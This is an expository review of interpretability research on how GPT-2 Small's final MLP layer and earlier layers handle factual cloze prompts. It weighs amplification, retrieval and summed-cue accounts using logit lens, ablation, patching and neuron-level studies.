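# How Language Models Complete Tightly Constrained Factual Prompts: Amplification, Retrieval and Summed Cues

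## The question and the parts of the model it concerns

A language model continues a text by scoring every possible next word. To find out which facts a model learned in training, researchers give it a factual sentence with the end cut off and check the score of the missing word. Psychologists have run the same test on human readers since the 1950s. Both fields call the test a cloze task and the truncated sentence a cloze prompt.

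GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, does fairly well on two such prompts. One ends in "300,000 km per", and its answer is "second". The other is "the capital of France is", and its answer is "Paris". Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found that the model ranks "second" first among all possible continuations and "Paris" fifth. Balogh also added up the contributions of about 3,040 of the 3,072 neurons in the model's last MLP layer (a late processing step, explained below) and ranked the whole vocabulary by that sum alone. In that ranking, "second" was still first, but "Paris" was 6,092nd.

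What does the model do differently on the two prompts? Balogh concludes from a test of 160 prompts that the last MLP performs "primarily amplification rather than independent retrieval". It strengthens candidate answers that the rest of the model has already produced, and does so best when the prompt leaves few options. Other researchers hold that MLP layers do retrieve facts, or that the answer is the sum of many weak cues.

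A model can reach the right word in several ways, so a correct completion doesn't show which one it used. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because its weights link the author to her birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. The researchers examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as cases of recall. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on shortcuts such as guessing from the name.

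### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A test that scores one token can therefore give full credit for only part of a word. For example, the answer to a prompt that ends in "created by Linus" is the token "Tor", the first piece of "Torvalds".

Each token enters the model as a vector, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then process these vectors in sequence. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. A component cannot overwrite an earlier component's output, but it can cancel that output by adding its opposite. The blocks are numbered 0 to 11, so the last MLP is in layer 11.

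The attention heads in attention layers are the only parts of the model that move information between word positions. In "the capital of France is", the prediction forms at the position of "is", so anything the model computes about France at the position of "France" must pass through some attention head to get there. An MLP layer handles one position at a time, so at "is" it can use only its own weights and what the residual stream there already contains.

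What an MLP layer adds is a sum over its neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the sum out neuron by neuron; with the constant terms that GPT-2 has, it reads

$$\text{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{3072} n_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad n_j(x) = \text{GELU}(k_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream (after a rescaling step called layer normalisation), $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, and $v_j$ is the vector it writes. The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. Training fixes $k_j$, $c_j$ and $v_j$, so only the strength $n_j$ varies from prompt to prompt.

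Much of the later dispute is about what $k_j$ matches. Suppose a neuron's $v_j$ pushes toward "Paris". If $k_j$ matches "this text concerns the capital of France", the neuron stores an association, a link in the weights between a subject and an attribute. If $k_j$ matches traces of "Paris" that earlier layers have put into the stream, the neuron enlarges a lead that "Paris" already has. The formula and the push toward "Paris" are the same in both cases.

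After the last block, the model computes a logit for each token $w$ in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and a vector $t_w$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The stream is a sum of vectors written by the model's components, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to calculate the share that each head, MLP layer or single neuron $c$ contributes, $f^c \cdot t_w$, where $f^c$ is the vector that the component wrote. This method, called direct logit attribution, holds fixed the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream. This is a simplification, because that number depends on the whole stream, but the shares add up only if it is fixed.

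A single logit means little on its own, because adding 5 to all 50,257 logits leaves every probability unchanged. The useful quantity is the margin, which is the answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. A margin of 2 makes the answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the rival. Ranks are easier to read but less precise. An answer at rank 1 may lead by a small or a large margin, and rank 6,092 still puts "Paris" in the top eighth of the vocabulary.

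### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Nothing stops a researcher from applying the final step early. One takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after some middle layer $\ell$, normalises it and compares it with the vocabulary vectors as if the model ended there:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the table of all the $t_w$. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this logit lens and found that GPT-2's middle layers often yield sensible guesses, which later layers refine. With lenses of this kind Balogh could say when each answer takes the lead in GPT-2 Small. After "Abraham", the token "Lincoln" is on top from layer 0. "Moon" overtakes "planet" at the MLP of layer 10. "Second", for the speed of light, reaches the top only at layer 11.

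That last reading seems hard to reconcile with amplification, but the two may be compatible. Layer 11 includes an attention layer as well as the last MLP, and "second" may have been a close runner-up after layer 10 or ranked much lower. Measuring the answer's margin just before and just after the last MLP would distinguish these cases, but knowing when it reaches rank 1 does not.

The lens also misses information that the model has. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" once and then repeats it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly under the lens until the last layers. Because the word appears in the prompt, the information must have been in the model all along, in a form that the final vocabulary table does not decode. A poor rank under the lens is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers had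 not found the answer.

Nor does the method carry over well to every model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for the models BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens's top guess was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. They built a corrected version, the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a learned translation for each layer:

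$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They keep the model fixed and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. In GPT-2 Small, the correction improves predictions in early layers, but the gain disappears in late ones. In Balogh's measurements, the logit lens ranks the actual next token first 8.6% of the time after layer 5, compared with 16.2% for the tuned lens. After layer 11, both do so 39.0% of the time.

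A translation trained to predict the final output can mislead anyone asking which layer supplied an answer. It may map "France, capital" onto "Paris", so that "Paris" shows up at a layer that held only "France" and "capital". Both lenses are better for forming a hypothesis than for confirming one. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call such readings correlational rather than causal in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

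### Two senses of "constrained"

Balogh contrasts "highly constrained completions" such as "300,000 km per" with "arbitrary associations" such as France and Paris. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) use "constraint" in a different sense in *Attention Satisfies*. They treat a factual query as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy, and find that Llama-2 models answer more accurately when they attend more to the tokens that express those constraints. In this sense, "the capital of France is" is as tightly constrained as a prompt can be, because only one city satisfies it.

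Wording constraint is how few continuations the wording leaves plausible, whether or not the model holds the fact. Factual constraint is how few answers the facts allow. "The capital of France is" has a loose wording, because "a", "one of" or "home to" could all follow it naturally, and this may be part of why "Paris" comes only fifth in GPT-2 Small. *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of the reverse, in which a woman shuts the window at night and locks the ... Nearly everyone would expect "door", but no fact about the world rules out "safe".

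| | The facts allow one answer | The facts allow many |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight wording** | "300,000 km per" (second) | "shut the front window and locked the" (door) |
| **Loose wording** | "the capital of France is" (Paris) | "showing people her newly installed" (refrigerator, among others) |

Even in the first cell, the completion depends partly on factual knowledge. "Km per" narrows the options to units of time, but without the number and the mention of light, "hour" is at least as natural as "second".

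The oldest measure of wording constraint is the share of people who supply the same word. Peelle and colleagues collected at least 100 usable answers for each of their 3,085 sentences. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour". For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answer was "hive", at 43%. The threshold for high constraint is a convention. *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* (Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood, 2018) counted a context as highly constraining if at least half of the volunteers agreed on a noun.

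One can also count the different answers. The count is easy to understand, but it depends on how many people one asks, and it treats a word that one person wrote like a word that half of them wrote. Entropy avoids the second fault by weighting each answer by its probability $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*Sentence-final completion norms for 2925 Mexican Spanish sentence contexts* includes two sentences whose only completions are "door" and "window". The entropy is just under 0.15 bits for the sentence with a 98 to 2 split and 0.99 bits for the one with a 55 to 45 split, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely candidates, about 1.4 for the "sour" sentence (0.48 bits) and 6.3 for the "hive" sentence (2.66 bits). In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a set of 619 ordinary German sentences, entropy ranges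 from 0 bits, where all 201 people wrote that a streetlamp gives off bright "light", to 6.60 bits, or nearly 100 effective candidates.

A language model can supply the same numbers more easily, since it produces a probability for every token. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) computes entropy from these probabilities. A model also picks up small differences that people's answers cannot show, because a word that one reader in a thousand would choose will be missing from nine out of ten samples of 100 readers. But a model is an imperfect substitute for readers, and *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that a model that predicts the next word better does not necessarily predict more like a human.

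The question about GPT-2 Small has a worse problem, because the last MLP helps produce the model's final distribution and lowers its entropy whenever it pushes one answer well ahead. A finding that the layer does well on low-entropy prompts would then be partly true by construction. Using human answers avoids this circularity, as does using entropies from a different model or from a lens reading taken just before the last MLP.

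Human answers are also an imperfect measure of how tightly a prompt's wording constrains its completion, because they depend on what people already know. Most adults would complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris", so the prompt would score as tightly constrained, but the score would reflect their knowledge of geography as much as the wording. The cleanest fix is to replace France with an invented country and see how much the answers vary. Saynova and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. They filled sentence templates with synthetic names, which no model can have memorised facts about, so any confident prediction had to come from surface cues.

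### Amplification, retrieval and partial cues

Amplification means that a layer enlarges the lead an answer already has from earlier layers. Suppose "second" leads "hour" by 1 logit when the residual stream reaches the last MLP, and by 3 afterwards. If the MLP is amplifying, it adds the 2 extra logits because "second" was already ahead. If the incoming stream were changed so that "hour" led, the MLP would widen the lead of "hour" instead.

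Independent retrieval means that a layer adds support for the answer from its own weights, whatever lead the answer already has. If we could erase every trace of "Paris" from the incoming stream but keep the information that the text concerns France and asks for a capital, a retrieving layer would still add support for "Paris". The layer is independent only of the answer's existing lead. It still needs information about the prompt from the stream, and its contribution may well correlate with the existing lead across prompts, because both depend on the same facts.

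A partial cue is a contribution that favours the answer along with other candidates, but is too weak to decide the output alone. If one component adds 2 logits to everything French and another adds 2 to every capital, "Paris" gains 4 while "Lyon" and "Rome" gain 2 each, though neither component raises "Paris" alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that factual recall works by adding such cues. This account is compatible with the other two, since a cue may itself come from retrieval, and a later layer may amplify the total.

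### Removing and swapping components

Ablation tests what a component contributes by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and recording the change in the margin. The replacement may be unlike anything the rest of the model received in training, so a drop in performance may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Averages are safer than zeros but can have the same problem. Rai and colleagues point out that if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real output falls. Ferrando and colleagues add that later components sometimes make up for the missing one, which hides its importance. This compensation cannot happen for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the vocabulary table come after it.

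Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. For example, one can run the model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", then repeat the French run with a single component's output taken from the Italian run. If the prediction moves from "Paris" toward "Rome", that component carried information that distinguishes the two countries. This tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. The reverse test puts the component's French output into the Italian run and measures how much of the "Paris" prediction returns, which shows whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

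Rai and colleagues recommend scoring such tests by the difference between the two answers' logits, because anything that raises both equally cancels out. This can hide the effect of partial cues. A component that raises the logits of all capitals raises "Paris" and "Rome" together, so a France–Italy comparison gives it a score near zero, no matter how much it helped keep "Lyon" from ranking first.

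## The view that the last layer amplifies an answer already present

The fullest case for amplification is Balogh's *Darkness Visible*, an April 2026 preprint that examines only the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, neuron by neuron. Balogh claims that attention has already put the answer to a factual prompt into the residual stream before this layer, which then amplifies or suppresses what is there. A good part of the evidence concerns suppression.

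### Twenty-seven named neurons and about 3,040 others

Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and recorded the activity of all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP. Twenty-seven behaved regularly enough for Balogh to name them. Seven of these, the "consensus" neurons, are active on 79% to 91% of all tokens. The other twenty form what Balogh calls an exception handler. One of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active on about 11% of tokens, and Balogh sorted the twenty into three groups by how often they are active on those same tokens.

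| Group | Neurons | What they do, according to Balogh | Share of the layer's output on exception tokens | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | push toward "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | lower wrong candidates, repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

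Balogh checked that the groups' outputs add up to the layer's output, to within rounding error. This is no evidence for this particular grouping, because the layer's output is a sum over neurons and any grouping would pass the same check. The evidence has to come from removing groups, so Balogh set each group's neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 32 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

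The Core neurons write more than half of the layer's output on exception tokens, but removing them has little effect on the model. Removing the Differentiators, which write less, has about six times the effect. Zeroing all twenty neurons in the handler raises perplexity by only 2.1%, from 31.79 to 32.44. The remaining 3,040 or so neurons were hard to interpret this way, and Balogh compares them to an encrypted database that a legible program consults. If the last MLP did store associations, they would most likely be in these neurons.

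### The consensus neurons and the crossover

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, had identified the seven consensus neurons a month earlier. On many tokens, a fixed linear map can closely approximate the last MLP. Balogh compared the 25% of tokens where this approximation is best with the 5% where it is worst. The seven neurons were active on 75% to 99% of the near-linear tokens, but on only 16% to 26% of the strongly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 was active on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the strongly nonlinear ones. It is active 94.7% of the time when none of the seven is active, and 0.5% of the time when all seven are.

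To check that this wasn't a by-product of comparing common neurons with a rare one, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one. The largest swing among them was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the real set. An untrained GPT-2 showed no swing. So the opposition is a real feature of the trained weights, but neuron 2123 doesn't cause it. Zeroing that neuron changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a board that displays a vote count, which can be taken down without changing the result.

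Balogh's labels for the consensus neurons are less secure. They come from inspecting the tokens on which each neuron is most active, and some changed between the two preprints. The label for neuron 2 went from "general punctuation" in March to "clausal continuation" in April.

The number of active consensus neurons predicts what the last MLP does to the word that actually comes next, which is the finding that matters for the amplification account. The middle column below comes from the April preprint and the right-hand column from the March one.

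| Consensus neurons active | Average change the MLP makes to the next word's probability | Rise in perplexity when the MLP is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.187 | 43.3% |
| 1 | +0.094 | 32.6% |
| 2 | +0.045 | 31.6% |
| 3 | +0.030 | 26.7% |
| 4 | +0.014 | 19.1% |
| 5 | −0.004 | 17.6% |
| 6 | −0.014 | 14.7% |
| 7 | −0.020 | 10.1% |

In the middle column, the MLP stops helping between four and five active neurons. Balogh resampled the text 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and none of the eight 95% intervals includes zero. About 89% of the tokens have five or more active neurons, so on most text the last MLP lowers the average probability of the correct next word.

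The right-hand column seems to contradict this, because removing the MLP makes predictions worse at every level. The two measures, average probability and perplexity, weight unlikely words differently. Suppose the model gives one correct word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and the MLP changes these to 0.85 and 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.43. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probabilities, so the tenfold gain on the unlikely word outweighs the small loss on the likely one, and perplexity over the two words falls from about 33 to about 11. A layer that slightly lowers the probability of confident predictions and raises that of unlikely words will look harmful by average probability and useful by perplexity.

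That is probably what the last MLP does when all seven neurons are active. On those tokens it moves 7,674 correct words into first place and 3,530 out of it, so accuracy rises even though the average probability falls. Balogh proposes skipping the MLP on these tokens and expects better predictions, but this looks wrong, because by the March figures perplexity on them would rise by about 10%.

The two preprints also differ on how often the neurons are active, although they use the same model and dataset. In the March count, 2.3% of tokens have no active consensus neuron, compared with 0.1% (206 of 204,800) in the April count. In an appendix to the April preprint, five of the seven neurons are active about as often on exception tokens as on others, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect opposition reported in March. A likely reason for the differences is that Balogh counted a neuron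 as active in March if its output was above 0.1, and in April if its output was more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction. The GELU function dips to about −0.17 for mildly negative inputs, so the April rule can count a neuron that is nearly off. The trend has the same direction in both preprints, but the headline figure of 0.187 depends on those 206 tokens and the looser April rule.

It is also hard to infer amplification on tightly worded prompts from this trend, because consensus tends to be higher when the next word is more predictable. Before the last MLP acts, the model's top guess has an average probability of 0.249 when all seven consensus neurons are active and 0.057 when none is. The MLP should therefore tend to lower the right word's probability on tight prompts, yet Balogh finds that it points to the answer on them. Both could be true, since the table averages over all kinds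 of words and factual answers are a small minority of them. Balogh doesn't report how many consensus neurons were active on the factual prompts, which would settle the matter.

### "Astronauts landed on the"

The crossover describes averages over ordinary text. To see what happens on a single factual prompt, Balogh took "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" and added up the last MLP's contributions group by group, reading off the favoured word after each step:

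1. Before the MLP acts, the residual stream already favours "moon".
2. Adding the five Core neurons shifts the prediction toward "the".
3. Adding the ten Differentiators pushes down wrong candidates.
4. Adding the roughly 3,040 unnamed neurons brings "moon" back, with the remaining probability spread differently over the other words.

Ten of twelve prompts followed this course. The two exceptions have answers that begin with a fragment of a word.

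Balogh chose the order of the steps. All 3,072 neurons act at once, and their sum is the same in any order, so the model never passes through a stage at which "the" is ahead. Adding the unnamed neurons first might remove the detour. Only the two ends of the sequence don't depend on the order, and "moon" was ahead at both, when the stream entered the last MLP and when it left.

That fits amplification but doesn't establish it, because a layer can preserve a lead without enlarging it, and Balogh doesn't give the margin between "moon" and its nearest rival before and after the layer. In step 4, the unnamed neurons may restore "moon" by cancelling the push toward "the", or they may add support for "moon" from their own weights, which would be retrieval. Balogh's 160-prompt test is relevant here because those neurons alone ranked the right answer in their top ten on only 18 prompts.

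The example also does not show that attention supplied the answer. Balogh credits attention, but in Balogh's own lens reading, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the MLP of layer 10. The last MLP may well have received a complete answer that an earlier MLP helped produce.

### The test of "knowledge neurons"

Balogh's most direct argument against storage in the last MLP uses integrated gradients, a method that others had used to argue for it. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a small set of "knowledge neurons" in the model BERT stores each fact, and they used integrated gradients to find these neurons. The method raises a neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its actual value, measures at each step how sensitive the answer's probability is to the neuron, and adds up the results. Neurons with high totals are the candidates for storing the fact.

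Balogh applied this to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 named neurons, about 40 times the 0.18 expected by chance (Balogh gives 36.5). Balogh concedes that chance is too easy a baseline, because the method selects influential neurons and the named ones are influential almost by definition. It is more telling that eight named neurons each appear in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, because a neuron that stored the fact about Paris should not also appear for Jupiter and the chemical symbol of gold.

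This argument works well for those eight neurons, but they account for nearly all of the overlap, because each appears in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists and together they fill an average of 6.4 to 7.6 places per list. That leaves about 12 or 13 places on each list for neurons outside the 27, and Balogh doesn't report whether those neurons differ from prompt to prompt. If they do, they are the natural candidates for storing particular facts.

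Balogh next zeroed each prompt's top 20 neurons, which should lower the answer's probability if those neurons stored the answer. The probability instead rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose by between 0.3 and 24.3 points on 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly moved on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one. Ablating attention heads lowered the answer's probability by 1.4 points on average. Balogh concludes that the top-scoring neurons push toward common words such as "the", and that removing them lets the factual signal from attention through.

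The result is good evidence that these neurons work against factual answers, and its consistency across prompts makes an accident unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the layer stores no facts. A high positive score in integrated gradients should mean that a neuron supports the answer, so it is odd that removing the top scorers helped. Perhaps the ranking counted strong effects in either direction, or the neurons behave differently when removed together. Either way, the experiment removed neurons that oppose the answer and may have left in place any that supply it. Zeroing is also a drastic change for neurons that are almost always active.

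The loss of 1.4 points is small, and it shows only that the ablated heads contributed something to the answers. It can't show that the facts are stored in attention, because heads also carry information that earlier layers computed at other positions in the sentence.

In the last part of the test, Balogh took five pairs of countries and copied the activity of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt into the other's, to see whether the model would then give the first country's capital. It never did, and the probability of that capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Five pairs are too few to establish a success rate, since transplants that worked 45% of the time would still fail in all five attempts about once in twenty. The tiny change in probability is more informative than the count, but the test was also weak. Many of the same neurons score highly on every prompt, so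 copying their activity from one capital prompt to another may change very little. Balogh treats the transplants only as a consistency check.

Together, the three results make it unlikely that GPT-2 Small stores its facts in the neurons that integrated gradients identifies in this layer. Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, which processes text in both directions.

### Damping and amplification in other work

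Two years before Balogh, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, had studied how models complete "the capital of X is". They combined 15 prompt templates with 15 countries and worked mainly on GPT-2 Small, with checks on larger models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Their question was how an MLP treats what the attention heads in its own layer have just written. They approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum

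$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_{h} w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

where $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and $b$ is a constant vector. A positive $w_h$ means that the MLP strengthens what head $h$ wrote, and a negative one means that it erases some of it. The approximation holds up fairly well. When Lv and colleagues put it in place of the real MLP outputs, the average logit of the right capital was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other.

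In layer 9, head 8 carries the country's name to the end of the prompt. It has the largest positive weight in that layer, which Lv and colleagues take as a sign that the MLP amplifies it. But the weight is only 0.08, so the MLP adds about 8% to what the head wrote. Head 11 has the largest negative weight, −0.64. Most of the amplification is relative. The country's name stands out mainly because the MLP removes much of what the other heads wrote.

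Layer 11 fits Balogh's account more closely. Most of its attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt and bring in common words such as "and" and "a". The last MLP gives most of these heads positive weights, some above 1, so it amplifies output that competes with the capital. The MLP's constant $b$ also points in nearly the same direction as the frequency-weighted average word of the training text (cosine similarity 0.933). Lv and colleagues raised the final probability of the right capital from 5.53% to 15.51% by preventing the heads from attending to the first token, and to 25.93% by also subtracting $b$ from the residual stream.

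They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because training heavily penalizes a confident wrong answer. They call the hypothesis about the final MLP anecdotal, since they could test it only in the GPT-2 family. Still, it agrees well with Balogh's finding that the Core neurons push toward common words and that removing top-scoring neurons helps factual answers. Both studies, using quite different methods, find that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small pulls the prediction away from the fact.

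The same study gives evidence that this account doesn't apply to every MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the capital first overtakes the country's name at the MLP of layer 10. Lv and colleagues fitted a constant vector for that MLP, and the part of it that affects the two words is closely aligned with the direction from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). The MLP therefore adds something that the heads in its layer did not. Because the vector is the same for every country, it can raise capitals over countries in general but can't encode that France goes with Paris. At least part of that link is in head 8 of layer 9, whose weights turn the bare vector for some countries into the names of their capitals. This is the best outside support for Balogh's view that the answer arrives through attention, although Lv and colleagues describe the head's contribution as only partial.

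Amplification also appears in larger and newer models, in a setting that shows what the MLPs amplify. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for lists such as three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To name a second city, a model must recall more cities and avoid repeating the first. In the late layers, from about layer 27, attention and the MLPs both lower the logits of answers already on the list.

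An MLP has no direct access to the earlier answers in the list, so its effect on them must depend on what attention brings to the final position. Yan and Jia tested this by blocking attention from the final position to the earlier answers and comparing the MLP outputs with and without the block. The MLPs suppressed the repeated answers more when attention could reach the earlier answers. This is a clearer case of amplification than any in GPT-2 Small, because the experiment removed the signal and measured the change in the MLPs' contribution. The MLPs amplify the suppression of a wrong answer, much as Balogh's Differentiators push down wrong candidates.

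The promotion of right answers looks different, because from the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers by much more than attention did. In the song and film lists, attention hardly promoted the answers and mostly carried the name of the artist or actor. If the answer's lead first appears in the MLPs' own output, they are doing more than amplifying a lead that attention established. Yan and Jia don't claim to have settled this. They write that a model may store the same fact in several places, so that recall and amplification alternate from layer to layer and are hard to separate. They also relied on a version of the logit lens, used one prompt template for each model and topic, and analysed only the lists that the models got right, which made up 10% to 15% of the song and film lists.

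### Neurons that regulate confidence

If the last layer mostly adjusts confidence, it should contain neurons that change the model's confidence without changing its prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found such neurons in the final layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

These "entropy neurons" have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logit of any word, because they write into directions of the residual stream that the vocabulary table maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons act through the final layer normalisation. When an entropy neuron adds a large vector in one of these directions, the stream grows, the normalisation shrinks every logit, and the probabilities move closer together. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's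 activity with its average and measuring the effect on the model's loss, first with the normalisation free to change and then with it held fixed. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed greatly for six entropy neurons, and for some of these little of the effect remained once the normalisation was fixed.

This mechanism can also amplify an answer. When an entropy neuron is less active than usual, every logit grows and the leading word's margin widens, whichever word that is. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second type, token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. Balogh's Core neurons, which push toward "the" and "and", look similar.

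Their findings also raise doubts about some of Balogh's labels. Balogh lists neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as a Differentiator that suppresses wrong candidates, but it is one of the entropy neurons, which shrink the logits of right and wrong candidates alike. In this case at least, Balogh may have mistaken a general loss of confidence for the suppression of particular words. Direct logit attribution would miss this effect because it holds the normalisation fixed.

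### Whether the account extends beyond GPT-2 Small

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated or criticised either of Balogh's preprints. In the March preprint, Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large but didn't find it in its clean form. In Medium, neuron 2123 was active on about 2% of tokens regardless of the other seven neurons. Large showed a weak trend in the expected direction.

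This failure means little, because Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. The numbering is arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 2123 in another. For GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also examined layer 11, in the middle of the model's 24 layers. A fair test would search each model's final MLP from scratch, and in April Balogh predicted that an equivalent structure would appear there.

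Balogh names layer width as the most important rival explanation. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP, compared with 4,096 in Medium and 5,120 in Large, and the sharp division between consensus and exception may be necessary only in narrow layers. In that case, we could infer little about larger models from the named neurons. The evidence for the damping of confident answers would still hold, since Lv and colleagues found it in models of different sizes and Stolfo and colleagues found neurons suited to it in five model families.

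## The view that MLP layers retrieve stored facts

Balogh examined only the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, at the last word position. Researchers who hold that MLPs retrieve facts mostly place the retrieval in earlier layers, at the position of the subject's name. Most of their evidence would therefore still hold even if Balogh were entirely right about the last layer.

### Keys, values and a small example

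The retrieval account starts from the formula for an MLP layer, in which each neuron $i$ matches the input against a pattern $k_i$ and writes a vector $v_i$ in proportion to the match. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is almost the same as the formula for a key-value memory, an earlier design for storing and looking up information, with $k_i$ as the key and $v_i$ as the value. Unlike a key-value memory, an MLP doesn't scale the match strengths to add up to 1, so hundreds of neurons can be strongly active at once.

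A toy layer with three neurons shows how an MLP layer could retrieve a fact. Suppose the residual stream has separate directions for "France", "Italy", "capital", "Paris" and "Rome". At the current position it contains 1 unit of "France", 1 unit of "capital" and nothing else. For simplicity, the layer uses ReLU instead of GELU, so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become 0.

| Neuron | Key | Threshold | Strength on this input | Value | Added to the stream |
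|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | France + capital | 1.5 | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 4 × Paris | 2 × Paris |
| B | Italy + capital | 1.5 | 0 + 1 − 1.5, so 0 | 4 × Rome | nothing |
| C | Paris | 0 | 0 | 4 × Paris | nothing |

Neuron A retrieves "Paris", because the incoming stream contained no "Paris" and the neuron's weights link France to Paris. Neuron C can only amplify "Paris" that is already in the stream. If an earlier layer had written 0.5 units of "Paris", C would also add 2 units, and its contribution would look just like A's. Erasing "Paris" from the incoming stream would reduce C's contribution to zero and leave A's unchanged.

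Geva and colleagues studied what the keys match by sampling 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the sentence beginnings mostly shared something shallow, such as a final word ("substitutes"), while in layers 10 to 16 they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

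To interpret a value, the researchers compared $v_i$ with the vocabulary table, took the top word, and checked whether it was the word that came next in the neuron's strongest training example. In the upper layers, the two words matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance, but they still differed for more than 96%. A layer's prediction also usually depended on more than one neuron. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

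The patterns were phrases and topics, and none of these tests involved a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. The study shows that MLP neurons link kinds of text to likely next words, a mechanism that a store of facts would need. Many researchers have since gone further and described MLP layers as retrieving stored facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, gives "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

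### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to facts. They had BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" for 27,738 facts, each phrased in several ways. They scored neurons in all 12 MLP layers by integrated gradients, which Balogh later applied to GPT-2 Small. To screen out neurons that respond to wording or grammar, they counted a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a fact only if it scored highly on most of the fact's paraphrases.

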